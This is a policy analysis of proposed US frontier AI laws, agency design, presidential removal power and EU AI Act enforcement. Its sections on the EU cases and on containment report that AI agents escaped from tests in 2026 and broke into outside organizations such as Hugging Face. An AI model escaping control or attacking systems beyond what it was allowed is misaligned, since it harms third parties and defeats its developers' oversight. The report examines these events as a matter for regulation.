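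It is therefore unclear who would supply the technical evidence for an emergency order. Before making a final finding, the department must apply any methods the secretary has published for assessing such risks, but the bill does not require the secretary to publish any. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can disregard the advice. Commerce could ask CAISI for help, since CAISI is part of the department, but that would again depend on informal cooperation.

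#### Deadlines

The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of rules, covering frameworks, IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. All three must go through notice and comment. A 60-day comment period would leave about four months to appoint the under secretary, hire staff, draft the rules and answer objections. Agencies often miss deadlines of this kind.

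A delay would affect some parts of the bill more than others. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, preemption would begin that day, because the clause sets no later date. The federal incident reporting system would open by late December, so companies might have no enforceable duty to report catastrophic incidents for almost six months, although California has required reports since January 2026. Frameworks and annual audits would start in July 2028. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, which would be late December 2028 if every deadline held. The requirement would never begin if the office licensed no IVOs.

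Some of the bill's supporters want to close this gap. An endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases includes a request that Congress keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. This would also reduce the harm if the new office started slowly.

#### Thresholds that only rise

The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could never lower them. Yet the bill also requires each threshold to capture the models and developers that pose a catastrophic risk. If a more efficient method let a company build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the under secretary could not lower the computing threshold to capture it, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

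This restriction is meant partly to assure small companies and universities that an official cannot bring them under the law later. Rising thresholds also make sense if 10^26 operations becomes routine for harmless models. The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill is more flexible. It would let the energy secretary propose a different definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

#### One route for the whole government

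The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue at once if officials tried to use any other means. This provision responds to the Fable shutdown in June. Under the bill, the department would have to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and hold a hearing on request.

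The drawback is that the system would depend entirely on the commerce secretary. If defense or intelligence officials believed that a model was about to cause a disaster and the secretary disagreed, they could not restrict it on that ground. The secretary also runs a department whose purpose is to promote American business. Congress could reduce the risk of inaction by adding to the bill a requirement that the secretary respond in writing to an IVO's referral within a few days.

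The clause would also be fairly easy to avoid. Officials could say they were acting against espionage or a smaller danger, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The clause would do little about informal pressure, such as the White House's request to delay GPT-5.6, because OpenAI was already free to refuse.

The bill's definition of "imminent" may also cause trouble. It covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this could include a present risk of a disaster years from now. A court might read the word more narrowly, but a secretary who wanted broad power could argue for the literal reading.

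### Anthropic's draft and Cantwell's framework

Two proposals from October 2026 differ on who would have the power to stop a model. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on October 16. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out principles from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat.

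| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough? | Developers set thresholds, and licensed IVOs judge whether their safeguards are adequate | Developers write safety plans, and outside evaluators review them | NIST writes standards, working with other agencies |
| Who tests? | Developers and private IVOs | Developers and private evaluators registered with Commerce | Government and independent experts |
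| Who can stop a model? | The commerce secretary, with court review later | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An auditor, by declining to confirm before release that the model meets the standards |
| What happens to state laws? | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides rules in the same three areas | Does not address them |

#### A judge decides

Anthropic's draft would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to Commerce. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft applies the rules to developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The rules would therefore cover a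 laboratory that spends heavily but has no sales, to which most of the FRONTIER Act would not apply.

The outside evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even if Commerce agreed with the evaluator, it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and that no other agency could act.

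Anthropic has an interest in this rule because it lost its best products for 18 days because of a letter alone. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, so the requirement need not be slow. However, before acting, the government would have to persuade a judge without technical training, possibly using classified evidence or test results that experts dispute.

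Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the bill, the government could not block a model likely to kill only a few people, and that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count. The first objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The second points to a real but limited difference between the two proposals. Anthropic's list covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and theft or extortion by a model acting without human oversight. Neither would cover a person who used a model to commit ordinary fraud.

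Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). The court requirement supports his comparison, because Anthropic's draft makes the government win its case before it can act, while the FRONTIER Act lets it act first and justify itself afterward.

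#### An audit before release

Cantwell's framework would shift the burden of proof to developers. NIST would write measurable standards for catastrophic risks, and developers could release a covered model only after an independent audit confirmed that it met them. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would also have to give qualified testers the necessary access and report incidents such as the failure of a critical safeguard. This is close to a licensing system in which an auditor, rather than a government office, approves models before release.

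*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, welcomed the role for NIST because the agency's guidance is usually voluntary and flexible. But Cantwell calls for enforceable standards. Once developers have to meet those standards to sell a model, NIST's documents would work as regulation, and companies would have far more reason to fight over the wording. The Cato Institute also faulted the framework for ignoring the differences among state laws.

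The framework depends more on progress in measurement than the other two do, because NIST would have to set a pass mark for frontier models. If NIST set the standards too early, auditors might approve dangerous models or block safe ones. If it waited, Congress would have to decide whether companies could release models in the meantime.

In September, senators including Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a mixture of these approaches. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also considering a role for federal courts in blocking releases. Using government auditors would keep developers from choosing their own examiners,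 but Commerce would need many more experts.

### Support and opposition

Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road," and his Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin stresses that it focuses on a handful of companies (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A single federal system would also spare companies filing similar reports in three or more states. Saxena reported that Democratic Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, spoke at the same conference as Obernolte and said that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits.

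Industry support makes a law easier to pass, but it may also mean that the law requires little beyond what companies already do. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a news service, told Broadband Breakfast that a federal bill modeled on those laws would meet less industry resistance for that reason. IVOs and emergency orders would go beyond the state laws, so the companies' position on those provisions better indicates how much regulation they will accept.

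Preemption drew the strongest objections to the June draft. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, and Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, both opposed limiting the states (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Carson argued that state legislators had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower, and Trahan's revisions would let states keep stricter laws. But such a federal minimum would give companies less of the uniformity they want.

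Other supporters of the bill think it requires too little of developers before they release a model. Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, one of its original cosponsors, wants to add requirements for keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill currently requires companies to report a loss of control but sets no specific standard for preventing one.

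President Trump said in September that existing laws already give the government adequate tools, which suggested to Reuters that he would not sign a bill regulating AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, an override would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

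## What does it take to set up an AI agency that works?

Even if a bill survived a presidential veto, the new AI regulator would begin without staff, rules or an established budget. Past agencies started fastest when they inherited experienced staff and half-finished rules from an older body, and an AI regulator would inherit little of either. The regulator would also answer to the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal, and its reasoning probably covers any agency that regulates companies.

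### How long earlier agencies took

Four bodies that Congress created give a rough idea of how long it takes to set up an agency. The budget and staff figures for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) and Mondaq's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*. Choosing each body's "first major rule" takes some judgment, because agencies usually issue procedural rules before important ones.

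| Body | Enacted | Began work | First major rule | Budget and staff | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | July 2010 | July 2011 | Money transfers abroad, January 2012 | $729 million requested for fiscal 2024; 1,723 staff in fiscal 2025 | Federal Reserve |
| Department of Homeland Security | November 2002 | January 2003 | Port and ship security, July 2003 | About $37 billion and 180,000 staff at the start | Appropriations and some fees |
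| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | October 1974 | January 1975 | Radioactive releases from reactors, May 1975 | Nearly $1 billion and about 2,800 staff in recent years | Appropriations, mostly recovered through fees on license holders |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | July 2002 | January 2003 | Audits of companies' financial controls, March 2004 | About $400 million and 900 staff in 2025 | Fees on public companies and brokers |

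Homeland Security and the NRC each issued a major rule about seven months after Congress created them. The CFPB took 18 months, and the PCAOB, which inspects the firms that audit public companies, took 19. Four cases can't prove a pattern, but the two faster agencies had fairly clear advantages. Homeland Security absorbed 22 existing agencies, and one of them, the Coast Guard, wrote the department's rule, which covered port security. Congress had let the Coast Guard issue a temporary version without first inviting public comment. The NRC took over the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been working since 1971 on the rule about radioactive releases that the NRC issued.

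The CFPB also inherited work from the Federal Reserve, which had already published drafts of the money transfer rule and of a larger rule on mortgage lending. The CFPB did not finish the mortgage rule until January 2013. The bureau had no director for nearly six months after it opened, and without one it could not use its new powers over lenders that are not banks. The PCAOB's first chairman resigned before the board had met.

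The FRONTIER Act would give its under secretary 180 days to finish three sets of rules. Each of these bodies needed longer than that for its first major rule. The new office might borrow CAISSI's testers and methods, but CAISSI has never written a binding rule or inspected a company.

Congress could shorten the wait by letting the office issue temporary rules first and take comments afterward, as the Coast Guard did. It could also tell the office to adopt existing requirements for the time being. The PCAOB did this in April 2003 with the accounting profession's own auditing standards, and the AI office could do the same with the incident reporting duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

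Building an agency out of older ones can create lasting management problems. Congress's auditors put the Homeland Security merger on their list of high-risk programs in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list in 2025. Another danger is making one agency responsible for both promoting an industry and regulating its safety. Congress created the NRC because the Atomic Energy Commission had done both for nuclear power. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department both duties for AI.

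### A protected budget did not protect the CFPB

Congress tried to make it hard to cut off the CFPB's funding. The bureau's director requests money from the Federal Reserve every quarter, up to a cap, rather than relying on annual appropriations. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. The next year Congress kept the mechanism but cut the cap for fiscal 2025 by 46 percent, from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

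The change of leadership mattered at least as much. In February 2025, President Trump made Russell Vought, a critic of the bureau, its acting director. Vought soon told employees to stop work, and about 1,400 of them received layoff notices that April (KIOS, *1 year into Trump's second term, a consumer watchdog agency*, 2026). The administration later argued that the Federal Reserve had no money to transfer because it was running at a loss. A federal judge rejected the argument in December and ordered Vought to request the funds. In a July 2026 letter, the CFPB (2026) requested $51.7 million for the quarter to comply with the court, but said it could do its legal duties with much less.

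The planned layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) are on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director, under an agreement with the staff union (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Even so, the staff shrank by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report published on December 1, 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit office. The bureau closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It has opened one new case since adopting its new priorities, down from between 8 and 56 a year in the past. The CFPB says the changes reduce the burden on business and respect the legal limits on its authority.

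A president who opposed AI regulation could do the same to an AI agency, however it was funded. The wording of the agency's duties would then matter a great deal, because a court can order an agency to do what a statute requires but has much less to enforce if the statute says only that the agency "may" act. H.R. 9363 uses "may" for the publication of CAISSI's evaluations.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

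The pay scale for most professional federal employees is capped at $197,200 in 2026. Frontier AI companies have advertised research jobs with base salaries from about $300,000 to more than $500,000, and company stock can be worth more than the salary. Someone who left one of these companies for the government would usually have to sell that stock, because conflict-of-interest law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances.

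In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review article by a team mostly from Stanford, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note that fewer than 1 percent of people who earned a doctorate in AI in 2022 went into public service. They add that a new agency might be able to hire experts only by taking them from other agencies. The turnover at CAISI suggests that keeping experts may be just as hard as hiring them.

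The CFPB shows what better pay costs. Congress let it set salaries outside the ordinary scale, and a restructuring plan from the CFPB put pay at $526.4 million of an $806.4 million budget for fiscal 2025. Divided among 1,723 employees, that is about $305,000 each, a figure that probably includes benefits. An AI agency with 200 people on similar terms would need:

200 × $305,000 = $61 million for pay

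If pay took the same 65 percent share of the budget, the total budget would be about $94 million a year. That is close to the $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 would support about 43 people. The real cost would be higher, because an AI agency would need to buy computing power to test frontier models, which the CFPB does not.

#### Three ways to get experts

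Congress can exempt some jobs from the normal pay scale and hiring rules. H.R. 9363 would do this for a few experts, with a salary ceiling of roughly $290,000. That might be enough for people who already want to do public work, but it would not match what AI companies pay. The PCAOB can pay more because it is legally a private nonprofit corporation, and its board members have earned more than $500,000 a year.

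An agency can also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities, state governments and nonprofit organizations can lend employees to federal agencies for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. For-profit companies cannot lend staff under this law. That restriction avoids a conflict of interest but excludes most people who have built a frontier model. Borrowing staff helps an agency start quickly, but the experts may leave just as its first rules take effect.

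Fees on industry would be a steadier source of money. If five developers split a $94 million budget equally, each would pay about $19 million a year. The FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest duties for developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would be less than 1 percent of such a developer's annual AI spending. Congress would need to set the fee by formula, because an agency with only five payers would depend heavily on each of them. The PCAOB partly avoids this problem by collecting most of its money from public companies rather than from the audit firms it inspects.

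### The president can dismiss the regulators

For 90 years Congress created commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had allowed this in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Court overruled that decision 6–3 on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case that began when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC.

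As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority argued that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single president. It concluded that anyone else who uses part of that power must answer to the president, who can enforce this only if free to dismiss them. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution never mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

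The Court said that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. It did not fully define that power, but it gave three examples of its use: issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house, and suing in federal court. An AI regulator would almost certainly do at least one of these. A bipartisan AI commission whose members serve fixed terms would therefore no longer reliably keep decisions about models away from the White House.

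#### What the ruling leaves open

On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*. That decision rests on the Federal Reserve's particular history, so it does little to help a new agency. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) suggests that courts may also treat bodies with more limited functions differently. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes the majority's remark that not all offices "necessarily come with executive power," though the majority's examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, not ordinary agencies.

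A body that tests models and publishes the results but issues no orders has a better claim to protection from presidential control than a regulator does. Congress could give its director a fixed term and leave rules and emergency orders to officials under the president's control. No court has ruled on an arrangement like this, and its value would depend on whether those officials had to consider the test results.

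Congress can still influence a regulator by requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for a vote, or a supermajority that includes someone from the other party. But these requirements make it easier to block action than to compel it. If an AI commission had too few members to vote, as the Election Assistance Commission did for four years, it could not suspend a dangerous model.

In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have created some agencies if it had known that presidents could dismiss their leaders. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects lawsuits over whether an agency keeps its powers when a court strikes down its leaders' protection from dismissal. If Congress included such protection in an AI statute, it would be wise to state that the agency keeps its powers even if a court strikes the protection down.

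### Courts will read the statute for themselves

Judges also defer less to agencies than they used to. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may find the agency's view persuasive but do not have to accept it.

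The major questions doctrine is stricter. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make a decision of great economic and political significance. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* places *Slaughter* in the same line of cases limiting regulators, along with *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which restricted the use of in-house judges. The Court held in *Jarkesy* that people the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud can demand a jury trial before they pay a civil penalty. An AI agency would therefore be safer seeking large fines in federal court.

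Suppose a law required developers to take "reasonable measures against catastrophic risk," and the agency decided that this let it require its approval before any frontier model was released. A court would probably strike that requirement down, because the law does not mention approval and control over the release of every leading AI model is surely a major question. The requirement would be much safer in court if Congress had written that no developer may release a covered model without the agency's permission.

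A precisely worded statute can suit a technology that changes every few months, because *Loper Bright* still lets Congress delegate a choice to an agency as long as the statute makes the delegation clear. Congress could state the agency's power exactly, such as the power to require hacking tests before release, and direct the agency to set the token budget and passing score by rule. A court would check whether the agency had stayed within its limits and explained its choice, but it would not choose the score itself.

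The FRONTIER Act already delegates some definitions by telling the under secretary to define which changes to a model are significant. It does not delegate the meaning of an "imminent" risk, which it defines ambiguously, so a judge would not have to defer to the commerce secretary's reading.

### Which tools could an agency make work?

Guha and colleagues examined four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, they asked whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether the government could carry it out. They found serious problems with all four, though some of these problems matter more than others for a law that covers only a few frontier developers.

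**Disclosure** requires information that a company can produce and an agency can check. Some proposals would have developers mark AI-generated material with a hidden signal, but according to the article, experts dispute whether this works reliably for text. Incident reports are more practical because they describe events that have already happened. Guha and colleagues recommend starting with them because they take relatively little expertise to collect and would show regulators where other rules are needed.

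**Registration** requires someone to verify the entries and pursue companies that do not file. In a sample of clinical trials, almost 55 percent broke the federal rules on reporting results. Penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone. The article also warns of a flood of filings, because one popular website alone hosted more than 120,000 models at the time. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude nearly all of them. But the article also notes that cheaper models keep catching up, so regulators may have to lower the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act would forbid.

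Licensing requires a standard that a product must meet, and a good standard depends on what the product is for. Car regulators can design a crash test because they know how cars crash. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that setting up the agency and criteria for a licensing system would take months or years.

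By August 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 950 medical devices that use AI. It partly solves the problem of frequent changes by letting manufacturers describe some future updates in advance, so that one approval covers them. This works best for a device with a narrow purpose. A frontier developer often cannot predict what an update will enable a model to do.

Auditing would spare the government from hiring all the experts itself, but only if the auditors are consistent and independent. Even health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to record a major violation. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, apparently limited what its auditor could examine, then announced that it had passed a civil rights audit and made people sign a confidentiality agreement to read the result.

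Who pays the auditor also matters. The article cites randomized trials in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the company they inspected did not pay them. It therefore recommends shared funds to pay auditors and an oversight body modeled on the PCAOB. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own IVOs. Congress could instead charge each developer a fee and have the under secretary assign the IVO.

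The article argued that fears about biological weapons might be exaggerated, because ChatGPT's answers were similar to information on Wikipedia. That comparison used models from 2023, so it is weak evidence of what models can do in 2026. The article's broader point still holds, since laboratories that make genetic material are another place to stop an attack, whichever model the attacker used.

### Capture, small firms and slow rules

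Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is high in AI because a few companies have most of the expertise, and an agency may depend on them for information and recruits. Companies can also shape the law. Pymetrics, another seller of AI hiring tools, created an audit tool and then worked with a political consulting firm to pass a New York City law requiring bias audits. According to Guha and colleagues, the campaign secured seven cosponsors for the bill.

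This risk exists even without an agency, as the private negotiations over Fable's return showed. A regulator that must hold hearings and give written reasons is easier for outsiders to check. Congress could also limit how soon officials may take jobs with the companies they regulated, although strict limits would make hiring experts even harder.

A related objection is that regulation protects large companies from small ones. Bringing a new medicine to market costs a median of $1.1 billion, by one estimate in the article, which few small companies can afford. Recent AI bills exempt developers below certain levels of revenue or spending to avoid this problem. The exemption answers most of the objection for disclosure and audits, where the main burden is the cost of compliance. It helps less with licensing, because a small company that crossed the threshold would suddenly have to meet agency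 standards that its larger competitors had helped to shape.

Critics also say that rules will always arrive too late, and the history of technical standards partly supports them. NIST and the FBI began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but a standard followed only in 1986. Agencies can get faster, however. The FDA's median review time was 2.8 years for drug applications in 1986 to 1992 and about ten months for standard drug applications in 2018, though researchers found that part of the gain may have come from accepting weaker evidence. An AI agency would also have to choose between faster decisions and stronger evidence, with much less experience of which evidence it can safely do without.

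### The case for existing regulators

The main alternative to a new agency is to use the ones that exist. Guha and colleagues list eight that already regulate some use of AI:

- the FDA, for medical devices
- the Department of Housing and Urban Development, for discrimination in housing
- the CFPB, for consumer finance
- the Consumer Product Safety Commission, for household products
- the FTC, for advertising and consumer protection
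- the Department of Transportation, for self-driving cars
- the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for hiring
- the Securities and Exchange Commission, for brokers and investment advisers

A single AI regulator would have to take over parts of this work or coordinate with all eight. The article argues against creating one for that reason, and because past government reorganizations have had disappointing results.

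The best argument for relying on these agencies is that they know what harm looks like in their own fields. The FDA can ask whether a diagnostic tool misses tumors in real patients, which is much easier to answer than whether a general-purpose model is safe. These agencies also have inspectors, established procedures and statutes that courts have interpreted for decades, so they could act sooner than the CFPB, which needed 18 months for its first major rule.

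Sectoral regulators lack AI expertise, but NIST could supply much of it. Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that evaluations by CAISI, which is part of NIST, help create a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators" (MeriTalk). One group of specialists could then serve eight agencies, so each agency wouldn't have to outbid AI companies for its own. The FTC's case against IntelliVision, which drew on NIST's tests, shows that this can work. Congress would have to avoid undermining the arrangement, which the confidentiality clause in Obernolte's own bill, H.R. 9363, might do.

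This approach is much weaker for dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use for a model. None of the eight agencies has clear authority over how a company trains a frontier model, protects it from theft or tests whether it can break into networks. If a model escaped its developer's control during testing, the event might fall outside the agencies' jurisdiction because it involved no patient, borrower or job applicant. Existing regulators also have uneven resources, as the CFPB's recent losses show.

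The two approaches can therefore divide the work by subject. A small office could handle the few developers of frontier models and the catastrophic risks that the state laws describe, while existing agencies regulate how hospitals, banks and employers use the products. This would avoid most of the duplication that Guha and colleagues fear, since the office would not need expertise in mortgages or medical devices. The boundary would still cause disputes. If a hospital's diagnostic tool failed because of a flaw in the underlying model, the FDA could order the manufacturer to withdraw the tool but would need the other office's help to get the model fixed.

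## What could multinational rules do that a US law cannot?

A federal AI office could order a company to withdraw a model in the United States, but it could not recall copies already downloaded abroad or inspect a laboratory in Beijing. Multinational rules could close some of these gaps if enough of the leading AI countries accepted them. One multinational law, the EU AI Act, already applies to American companies without any act of Congress. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models.

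### The gap in national law

When a California company sells access to a model over the internet, the model stays on the company's servers and US courts have jurisdiction over the company. A model is harder to control once its weights are published. If a Chinese developer releases a model's weights, as Moonshot AI planned to do with Kimi K3 in July, Congress can forbid American firms to host the model, but a criminal in another country can still run a private copy.

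Accidents cross borders too. AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 attacked websites in Europe, Australia and the United States, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Australians therefore depended on safeguards at foreign laboratories that their government had no power to inspect. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September that none of its members could contain the threat alone (The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

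The argument for multinational rules is weaker for the United States than for most countries, because most frontier developers are American. CAISI estimated in 2026 that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, so a US law would cover the most capable models when they first appeared. Within a year, though, a foreign company might offer a similar model without the same safeguards.

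Binding rules that cover several countries can take several forms. Under a treaty, governments make promises to one another, and each adapts its own laws to keep them. A treaty can also set up inspections, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. An EU regulation applies directly to companies in all 27 member countries, and the European Commission can itself fine an AI developer. Countries can also pass matching national laws and accept each other's test results without creating a shared authority.

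### What the EU AI Act requires

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on.

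The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission can change that figure or designate a dangerous model that falls below it. The FRONTIER Act would let its under secretary only raise thresholds. The EU's list of risks is also longer. It includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

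A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act.

The Commission acts through its AI Office, whose powers 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out by article. The office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and insist on access to it (Article 92), and order a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher limit at this turnover:

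€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A company with annual revenue of €50 billion could owe an EU fine of €1.5 billion. The highest penalty in the three American state laws is $3 million. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the EU can fine a company just for refusing an information request, wherever the company has its headquarters.

### The first cases against American companies

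The Commission started with information requests, and by September 1 it had written to more than 30 unnamed companies about security and copyright (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organizations during tests. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

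On November 6 the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents have been doing. A duty to report incidents works only if the developer notices them, which is also a weakness of the American state laws.

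The Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. No company has yet paid a fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

#### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

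The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore cannot act on the escapes, because they happened during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules to testing itself. But the official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, Punto Informatico reports. Under a different theory, described by Bloomberg's sources, the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

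The text of the law supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions," which the Act defines as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system's intended use. An agent that attacks a real company is acting outside the laboratory, but nobody intended these attacks. The Commission would have a better case if the model that escaped was already on sale in Europe, because its developer would then have had a continuing duty to reduce its risks.

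The Commission may also need to show that the attacks had an effect in Europe. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked, is an American company with many European users. Bloomberg reports that the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected EU-based organizations.

If EU judges accept the companies' likely defense, the EU Act would not cover a stage of development at which models have already caused harm. An American law could cover that stage. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make large developers report regularly on the risks of models they use only internally, whether or not they later sell them.

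### Where Europe's influence ends

The EU's AI Act affects American companies because they want European customers. A company can build a separate version for Europe, leave the market, or follow the EU's rules everywhere. Legal scholars call the last outcome the Brussels effect. It is most likely for duties that a company cannot easily limit to Europe. A developer can label AI-generated pictures for European users only, but securing a model's weights against theft also benefits Americans.

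A company can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with a model that could interpret images, citing regulatory uncertainty. If the Commission ordered a dangerous model off the European market, people in the United States could keep using it unless its developer chose to withdraw it there too.

Political pressure is another limit. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of severe consequences, Soares reports. The Commission might impose smaller penalties to avoid a trade dispute, even with a strong legal case. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urges active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

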